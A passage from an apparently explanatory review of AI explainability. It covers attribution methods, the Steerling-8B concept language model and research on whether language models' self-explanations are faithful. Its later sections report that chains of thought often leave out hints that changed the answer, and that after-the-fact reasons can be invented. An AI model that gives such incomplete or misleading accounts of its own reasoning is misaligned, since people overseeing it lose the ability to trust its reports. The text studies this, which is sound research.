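Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets to see whether ordinary training avoids the problem. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing, both on the direction of change and on whether the output was sensitive to a feature. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

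This need not conflict with SHAP's good result in Selbæk and Hammer's study, because the two studies use attributions differently. One attribution gives the height of a curve at one point. The direction of change is the curve's slope, which is visible only when someone plots the attributions of many cases together, and an applicant usually gets only the attributions for their own case.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least ε when one feature moves by up to δ, and the output can't change faster than L per unit. With n random tries, the chance of detecting such a change is at least

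1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries give a 92% chance. When ten features can change together, it takes roughly 20,000 tries to get above 90%. The formula needs the limit L, so even this direct method relies on the model being well-behaved.

### Explanations that fail simpler tests

Some popular methods have trouble meeting an easier requirement, that the explanation depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced an image network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed its saliency maps. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map even after the trained weights were gone. Its maps resembled the output of an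 edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using any trained model. With Integrated Gradients, people could still make out the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, so a plausible map is poor evidence that the network has learned something sensible.

Later work has made this test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so some of the change in a map may be noise. Researchers still run the test, but *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, uses it as one diagnostic among several.

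A map can pass a test and still be vague. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that classify heart traces, points out that highlighting one wave could refer to its height, shape or timing. Maps from networks that differed only in their random starting point also had an average correlation of just 0.52. As with the additive models' conflicting curves, each map may be true of its own network, but a cardiologist couldn't treat one map as a discovery about the heart.

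*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this kind of instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. If two features are near-duplicates, one good model may rely mostly on the first and another on the second. No single ranking of the two features is then true of both models, so a ranking must either change between models, be false of at least one, or leave the two features unranked. The proof is machine-checked and holds for any type of model, including self-explaining ones.

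Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give weight to suppressor variables, such as the patient's sex in the blood-marker formula. They add that these explanations would pass a common test of faithfulness, which removes a feature and checks whether accuracy drops, because the model predicts worse without the suppressor.

Other tests can reward bad explanations. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether five established quality measures rated them worse. Two measures that favour short, concentrated explanations rated the damaged version better about two thirds of the time.

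An organisation may also want to mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that the owner of a racially biased classifier can make both methods produce innocent-looking explanations of it. Self-explaining models offer no general protection against this, as Azzolin and colleagues showed with their graph networks.

### When there is no alternative

People sometimes have no choice but to use a post-hoc method. A journalist or regulator investigating somebody else's model can't redesign it. An applicant rejected by a neural network needs the reasons for that decision, which a better model built later can't provide. For photographs and open-ended text, a fully readable model may be far less accurate. Researchers have to study a language model's neurons after training to learn what they do. Post-hoc methods also help to check the opaque parts of self-explaining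 models.

In these cases, how useful an explanation is depends on its purpose. Günther and colleagues accept uninformative explanations as rough guides for debugging or exploring data, where someone can investigate a misleading hint and discard it. They object to relying on them in legal or safety-critical decisions, where the recipient may be unable to check them.

A lender can sometimes answer a narrow question, though, without assuming anything about the model. Lender B's applicant owes £18,000. The lender could run its network on every whole-pound amount of debt from £0 to £18,000, keeping everything else fixed, and give the applicant a complete list of the amounts that lead to approval. A computer can do those 18,001 runs quickly, and the list would be correct however erratic the network was. If income could also take any whole-pound value up to £50,000, the lender would need about 900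 million runs, and if all forty inputs could vary, no computer could finish.

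## A language model trained to break down its own outputs

A bird classifier with a concept bottleneck chooses among 200 labels, but a language model can write about anything. It builds text from *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and may have 100,000 to choose from. Guide Labs has built a bottleneck for this harder case, with 33,732 named concepts compared with the bird classifier's 112. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion fitted numbers. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), calls it the first inherently interpretable language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) gives the full account.

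### Splitting a score

Like other language models, Steerling gives every token a score, and a higher score makes the token more likely to appear next. A large neural network called a transformer first turns the text so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model computes the scores straight from h, whereas Steerling splits h into three lists that add up to it:

h = k + u + ε

Each named concept has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends on the text, and a *direction*, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each concept's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get the list k. It calculates the list u the same way from 101,196 further concepts, which it learned in training without anyone defining them. The list ε is the remainder. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in k + u + ε, so it splits into the same three parts.

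Here is an invented example. The text is "The wound was infected, so the doctor prescribed", and the token is "antibiotics".

| Part | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bacterial infection" | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| "Clinical tone" | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| "Dosage instructions" | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Discovered concept 48,201 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Other discovered concepts | | | 1.2 |
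| Remainder | | | 0.8 |
| Total score | | | 8.0 |

The sum is exact, but half of the score comes from unnamed parts. These parts can matter even more in a comparison between two tokens. Suppose "painkillers" scores 6.0 and also gets 4.0 from the named concepts. "Antibiotics" then scores 2 points higher, and the whole difference comes from unnamed parts. The named concepts explain why a medicine was likely, but not why the model produced "antibiotics" rather than "painkillers".

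The sum is also exact by definition, because the remainder ε is defined as h minus the other two lists. The three would add up to h whatever directions the developers had used, even random ones. The split is meaningful only because of how they trained the model. Training penalises the model when the strengths of the named concepts don't match labels on the text, when the discovered concepts fail to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and when the two groups overlap. It also switches off the remainder at random, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

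Removing the remainder altogether would leave only concepts. When Madsen, Ismail and colleagues tried this on a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test where guessing gives 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the remainder.

### How much of the output has a name

In February, Guide Labs reported that more than 84% of the contribution to each token came from concepts. The August paper gives 87.6% for the base model, which continues a text, and 89.3% for a version trained to follow instructions. These figures count named and discovered concepts together. By this measure, the "antibiotics" example scores (4.0 + 3.2) / 8.0 = 90%, although named concepts contribute only 4.0 of the 8.0. The published percentages therefore don't show how much of Steerling's output comes from concepts that a reader could recognise.

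They can also make the remainder look less important than it is, because the calculation ignores plus and minus signs. If the named concepts contribute +10, the discovered ones −9 and the remainder +1, concepts get credit for 19/20, or 95%. But the score is only 2, and removing the remainder would halve it. Guide Labs found that removing the remainder from the finished model made little difference on several benchmarks, which suggests that such cases don't dominate, though those tests left the discovered concepts in place.

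People can try to name the discovered concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that most discovered concepts score about 0.20–0.30 on a measure of coherence, against 0.35–0.45 for the named ones, though the two groups overlap a lot. A name given this way is a post-hoc explanation of one part of a self-explaining model, and it needs the same checks as any other post-hoc explanation.

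### Asking what would happen without a word

A user may also want to know which words in the prompt mattered. The obvious test is to remove a word and see how the score changes, but this can mislead with an ordinary language model. Its training data rarely includes text with words missing, so its output may change just because the input is unusual.

Steerling learned to write by filling holes. During training, the developers replaced random tokens with a *mask*, a special token that stands for missing text, and the model had to predict the originals. The share of masked tokens varied from about 5% to 95%. Steerling also writes this way: it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, beginning wherever it is most confident. A mask is therefore a familiar input that means "no information here", and the effect of a word is

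score with the word − score with a mask in its place

Suppose the prompt is "The patient is allergic to penicillin, so the doctor prescribed", and the model gives "erythromycin" a score of 6.0. If masking "penicillin" lowers that score to 2.5, the word contributed 3.5 points. The developers kept masking the user's message as well as the answer when they trained the model to follow instructions, so that masking would remain a fair test of how much a word in the prompt contributes.

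The software that comes with the model calculates something slightly different, using Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline, so the path runs from the mask to the actual word. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, never on a blend such as half mask and half "penicillin", although Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe the path as made of states the model was trained on. Masking each word outright would avoid this problem and take one run per word.

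Steerling also provides a third kind of explanation, a list of passages from its training data that resemble the output. The developers say these passages didn't necessarily cause the output. The similarity also depends partly on another model, which indexed the passages, and on a separate network that converts Steerling's internal numbers into that model's.

### Five conditions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if training makes its explanations meet five conditions. The first three concern cause and effect inside the model, and the last two concern meaning.

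| Condition | What it requires | How far Steerling's design guarantees it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The things named in the explanation are part of the computation | Guaranteed for concepts |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what an intervention will do | Guaranteed for changes to a concept's strength in the last step |
| Validity | Training covered the kind of intervention used | Guaranteed for masked words; concept changes needed extra training |
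| Interpretation | Each description is accurate | Has to be measured |
| Coverage | The explanation accounts for at least a stated share of the output and reports the rest | The rest is always reported; its size has to be measured |

In the "antibiotics" example, setting "bacterial infection" to 0 and holding everything else fixed must lower the score by 2.7. In practice, though, Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers of the transformer, and the later layers process the change in ways that can't be predicted from the sum.

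Steering also had a validity problem. Late in the main training run, some rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the developers steered the model toward them. The model had not encountered steering in training, so the developers added four short training phases in which it had to respond to steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, a combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before the extra training.

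The paper says that inherent interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". It is a guarantee about particular questions, and the developers don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A user who learns that "bacterial infection" had a strength of 0.9 still doesn't know how the transformer's 32 layers produced that number. As in the image classifiers, the last step is readable, but the computation before it is still a black box.

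### Whether the names fit

The training text had more than a trillion tokens, too many to label by hand, so the developers had a language model, Mistral Small, write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had Mistral Small name the rest and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled all the training text with the resulting concepts. Mistral Small rated the relevance of this model's labels on passages it hadn't been trained on, giving them an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means weakly related and 3 moderately related.

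The developers checked the names with people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in its passages. For instance, "pitcher" might be a hundred times as common in passages about baseball as it is overall. Nine people saw the lists without the names, suggested their own names and rated how clearly each list formed a single concept. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of the ratings, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

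Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written them.

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library-style classification | 2.08 |

So the automatic names are at least as good as names people write after seeing the same words. Agreement among the raters was only moderate. For 53 of the 100 concepts, they all agreed on whether the word list was coherent. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues note that the study supports their method of naming concepts but doesn't show that each name is correct, and that some concepts needed expertise the raters may have lacked.

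The study compares names with words in the training text, so it doesn't show what the concepts do inside Steerling. To test that, the developers took the tokens that each concept raises most and had Mistral Small rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Mistral Small had also written the names, so it may have overlooked the same things when rating them.

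It also received only the tokens whose scores a concept raises. When the developers tried to suppress "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its direction, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up, because the concept normally pushes them down. They fixed this by subtracting the concept only from tokens it raises. Still, a reader who sees "academic and commercial publishing" in an explanation has no reason to suspect an effect on "breakpoints". The paper's four measures of interpretability could also miss concept leakage, since none tests for it directly. In the paper's example of leakage, a score called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender.

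Nobody in these studies used the explanations to predict what Steerling would write or how an edit would change it. It is unknown whether the explanations give readers a correct understanding of the model, a test that several simpler models failed.

### The cost in performance

The developers trained ordinary and concept versions of two kinds of language model at various sizes, and concluded that concepts impose a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The extra parts certainly take up a smaller share of the parameters, falling from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling. By the developers' measures, the concepts also became more accurate and better separated in larger models.

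The evidence on how much concepts reduce performance covers a narrower range of computing power than the paper suggests. The paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets it lists for the comparison run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for concept models, ranges of about 17-fold and 31-fold. Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest of these budgets, and the developers didn't train an ordinary model at that size for comparison. They show that a curve fitted to the small concept models predicts Steerling's error fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72). That makes a sudden collapse in performance at scale less likely, but doesn't show how much better an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts would have been.

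Comparisons with other companies' models can't settle this, because their training differed in many ways. Steerling's base model averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, average from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. They used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so Steerling does fairly well for the computing power it used. After training to follow instructions, it falls further behind, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks against a mean of 45.4% for five similar models.

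Part of the gap comes from training choices unrelated to concepts. The developers masked too much text late in the main run, which lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter from its best, and they included too little mathematics and code. A further 150 billion tokens of training repaired much of the damage. Instruction training then produced the version most people would want to use, but it made the explanations less cleanly separated. The measure of overlap between named and discovered concepts, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

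### An outside test on medical triage

All of the evidence above comes from the company that makes the model. Basu, Patel and colleagues tested the model independently in March 2026 (*Interpretability without actionability*). They used 400 medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, to test whether editing concepts could correct the model when it missed a hazard.

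Before any edits, Steerling flagged only 51 of the 144 hazards. Of the 132 that one physician had written for the study, it flagged 47 and missed 85. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each case's type of hazard.

| Edit | Missed hazards it now caught (of 85) | Caught hazards it now missed (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values seen in correct answers | 19 | 24 |
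| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Editing the relevant concepts did no better than editing random ones. Strangely, switching hazard concepts off also revealed some hazards. After the random edits, the model flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught, so its new answers were only weakly related to its old ones.

Chance may account for part of this. Basu and colleagues let the model choose its words partly at random for the unedited answers, and they mention turning this off only in experiments on another model. If it stayed on for the edited answers, some would have changed even without an edit. Guide Labs' February release was also a base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions like these. The researchers also describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% of them are.

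Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that anyone who can see and edit a model's concepts can fix its mistakes. The guarantee applies to one token's score at a time, given the text so far. A missed hazard is a fault in a whole answer, and an exact sum for each token doesn't show which concept to change.

Another group used the explanations to study a change in the model's behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gave Steerling 45 medical prompts and added examples that made its answers more overconfident. The concepts that shifted most were for procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. This could help someone investigate overconfidence, but the experiment didn't test whether the concept names were accurate.

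### Models trained to be checked

Steerling's masks are a separate idea from its concepts and would be useful without them. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues suggested several approaches between the intrinsic and post-hoc camps. One is to design a model so that it is easy to measure whether an explanation of it is faithful. Another is to train the model until its explanations become faithful.

Suppose LIME reports that "dull" was the most important word in a negative film review. If the classifier was trained on reviews with masked words, anyone can check this by masking "dull", then masking other words instead, and comparing the effects. If "dull" matters no more than a random word, the explanation is wrong. The classifier only has to give sensible outputs when words are masked, not explain itself, so developers can keep an ordinary architecture and use whichever post-hoc method does best.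 Andreas Madsen, who worked on both papers, had earlier used masking this way when adapting already trained models to new tasks. Steerling extends it to all of training.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers instead forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each simple task they chose, they then removed everything the task didn't need, which left a small *circuit*. One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. In that circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies the right kind to the end.

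Unlike Steerling, a sparse transformer has readable steps before the last one. But its neurons aren't labeled, so researchers have to work out what each one does and test their answer. The drawbacks are also much clearer than Steerling's. Sparser models were easier to understand but less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of Steerling's size.

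### Whether ordinary neurons were readable all along

Both projects start from the view that ordinary networks are hard to read. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the usual reason, *superposition*, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts overlap, so one neuron might respond to dogs, tax law and French verbs, and researchers have to untangle them afterwards.

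The neurons may be less tangled than that. For example, a neuron that signals dogs when positive and tax law when negative has two clear meanings if we count positive and negative signals separately, though it looks muddled if we count them together.

If most neurons turned out to be this easy to read, there would be less reason to build concepts into a model. A developer could train the most capable model available and label its neurons later. But the labels would still be post-hoc explanations, and a model of Steerling's size has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a complete list would help most readers about as little as lender E's two thousand rows. Someone would also have to find out how the neurons work together.

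Being able to read information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it, either. Basu and colleagues also studied Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. A simple formula fitted to its internal numbers separated hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, yet the model itself flagged only 45% of the hazards. The formula may have relied partly on writing style, since a single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. Shifting the internal numbers towards those of correctly flagged cases fixed 19 of 79 misses but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. This worked better than concept editing did in Steerling, though the researchers calculated the shift from the same cases they tested it on.

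## Language models asked to give their reasons

Few people who use a language model will look at its concepts or neurons. To find out why it gave an answer, they ask it, and it writes a reason. That makes any chatbot self-explaining in the plainest sense, even without the built-in concepts of Steerling-8B. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, the medical program MYCIN already had an explanation system in the 1970s. But MYCIN applied written rules and could show a doctor which ones it had used, while a language model has no such list to show.

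### Reasons before an answer and after it

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own, so the reasoning can be part of the computation that produces the answer. How much the reasoning affects the answer depends on the task. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it, the effect on the answers varied widely between tasks.

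If a user asks a model for its reasons after it has answered, those reasons can't have affected the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that the model produces them in a further run, with the answer as part of its input. The model could therefore make up a likely reason from the question and the answer alone, without using whatever led to the answer. In some of Eftekharizadeh's tests, the model had to explain an answer that the researcher had written for it.

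Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot, which recommends refusing it. When the officer asks why, the chatbot replies that the applicant owes too much. A second chatbot that saw only the application and the word "refuse" could have given the same reason.

When a chatbot gives a reason after making a decision, the reason is post hoc, even though the same model produced both. The usual division between self-explaining models and post-hoc explanations therefore does not hold here. The chatbot's reason may even be less reliable than a list of weights from LIME, because LIME runs the model on altered inputs, while a chatbot can write a reason without testing anything.

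### Hints that go unmentioned

One way researchers test faithfulness is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion that the answer is B, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to B, the hint caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Young reports a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave models some prompts that attributed an answer to an expert, and others that contained example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the features.

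In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They gave the models six kinds of hint and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so a longer, more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

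Young then gave the same kinds of hints to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and a newer relative of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate. The low rates from 2025 therefore don't apply to reasoning models in general. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that a long chain of thought tends to repeat whatever is in the prompt, whereas a short answer doesn't. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

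These percentages depend a lot on the counting method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Another weakness is that the test considers only hints that changed the answer. As Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a measure should also penalise a model for mentioning factors that made no difference. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by mentioning every hint it received.

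### Counterfactuals that models write for themselves

A user can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. Anyone can check the reply by giving the model the altered input in a new conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each of the three tasks had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could test every model on all of them and find the smallest change to the input that would actually have reversed each answer.

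When researchers simply asked a model for a counterfactual, it nearly always changed the model's answer but was much larger than necessary. Counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 reversed its answer every time, but on heart disease they overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the distance between the two most different patients possible. When o3 had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms and four bathrooms.

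The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would reverse their answer. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over the seven models, because most of the changes were now too small. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task. Random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain these failures. The researchers put the income questions to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed with all 50.

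Both kinds of reply are poor explanations. It is true that o3 would value a mansion at more than $1.5 million, but so would nearly any sensible model, so the user learns almost nothing. A claim that one more bathroom would have been enough would be much more informative, but such claims were usually false.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rewrite film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications would change. The share of rewrites that succeeded rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their changes to the words that people had marked as evidence. But replacing "dull" with "brilliant" would change almost any classifier's verdict on a film review, so success may reflect knowledge of film reviews more than self-knowledge.

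Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models name the key evidence first and then change it. The resulting edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked, but reversed the answer less often. Readers might well have preferred these explanations, even though they were less faithful.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

The strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a later study also led by Harry Mayne. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that tests with hints will stop working as models get better at ignoring the hints. They propose testing simulatability instead, meaning how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

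For example, a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer then has to guess what the model will predict for another patient, who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The observer always sees the model's first answer, and guesses once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

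If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. On balance, the explanations removed 30% of the observers' mistakes. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled people.

This measures faithfulness and informativeness together. Lender D's printout would score zero despite being true, because it would not improve observers' guesses. The measure is less strict than the formal definition of an informative explanation, since it counts better guesses as well as conclusions reached with certainty.

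Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Five language models served as observers. Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for predictions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

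Explanations might help only because they contain the reasons anybody would have for a model's answer. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the gains for the three best models in each family.

| Family | With the model's own explanations | With another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
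| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers more than another model's did, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so the observers could have learned most of what they did from another capable model.

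The results also come from yes-or-no questions about a few named features, with language models as observers. People might learn more or less from the same explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which also found positive results, treats this kind of test as a measure of how useful an explanation is. On that view, the score depends on both the explanation and its audience.

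The benefit disappeared in a study of less orderly questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising answers to prompts from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 tries, for instance by giving the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, so a good explanation of its answer would mention those names.

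Karvonen and colleagues asked two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own surprising answers. Observers then had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Those who saw the explanations predicted no better than those who saw only the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues think the type of task may explain why their result differs from the positive study's. A long prompt contains many possible causes, whereas a patient's record has only a few. The failure on surprising answers considerably limits the positive result, because people are most likely to want an explanation when an answer surprises them.

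### Training models to report on themselves

Models may explain themselves badly because nobody has trained them to do it well. Cheah and colleagues tried to fix this with rewards. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It might answer that Jordan wants to be helpful, but switch to wanting credit if Jordan "secretly" stays late. The model then gets a reward for mentioning the inserted word only if the word mattered:

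| | Explanation mentions "secretly" | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changed | reward | no reward |
| The answer stayed the same | no reward | reward |

The correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions not used in training. But training on neutral insertions helped only a little, or not at all, with another kind of insertion, such as a user's opinion. Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models got better at this but still left the influential words out of their explanations.

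*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) presents a training method that rewards chains of thought for helping an observer predict the model's answers to altered questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general ones. Success with planted hints may therefore be weak evidence of success in ordinary use.

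Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, using records of thousands of experiments on them. The models could also do this for new kinds of prompt. But a different model trained on the same records predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the first model had apparently learned facts about itself that an outsider could learn too. Training the models to write explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

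Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing tools to find out what parts of Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation respond to, such as the names of cities. They then trained several models to write these descriptions directly. Another language model scored the results out of 100 for agreement with the descriptions from the tools:

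| Model that wrote the descriptions | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, describing itself | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 |
| Copying the description of the most similar part | 58.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B described itself better than the larger model and the unrelated one did. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage when models had to predict the effects of removing words from the input or changing internal numbers. But the earlier version described Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B described itself. The advantage seems to come from having similar internals, and doesn't require a model to observe itself.

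In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model that gives the explanation isn't quite the one it describes, either, because training changes the copy that writes the descriptions but not the original. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. It amounts to a post-hoc method that uses a modified copy of the model to explain the original.

Training could also change a model's behaviour to fit its explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains for consistency between the two and judges an explanation by how well it lets an observer predict the model's behaviour. One of its examples is a model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a bad rule, but if the model followed it, users could predict which requests it would refuse.

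Another option is to have a separate program explain the model's behavior. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained one network to reduce a language model's internal numbers to a short list of concepts, and another to answer questions about the model from that list. When the language model refused a harmful request, it typically gave users' safety as the reason. The second network gave legal liability instead, and concepts related to liability were active. Liability might be a reason the model left out, but an active concept did not necessarily cause the refusal. Karvonen and colleagues tested three other tools that read a model's internal numbers, and none helped observers predict the effects of edits.

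### What behaviour can't settle

An accurate self-report doesn't prove that a model has used information about its internal state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal numbers. Simple classifiers given only the input did about as well, so the models could also have predicted the labels from the input alone.

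Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which researchers add a concept directly to a model's internal numbers and ask the model whether it detects the change. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four models often wrongly reported tampering in this condition. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual without being able to identify the cause.

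Omissions from a model's explanation are ambiguous too. Eftekharizadeh began each question with a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. This made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked for their reasons, two of the models credited the expert in fewer than 2% of cases, and the third did so in 6.4%.

This may be because the run that wrote the explanation ignored the expert's opinion, or because the opinion influenced the explanation without appearing in it, for example by leading the model to choose arguments an expert might use. The text could be the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models.

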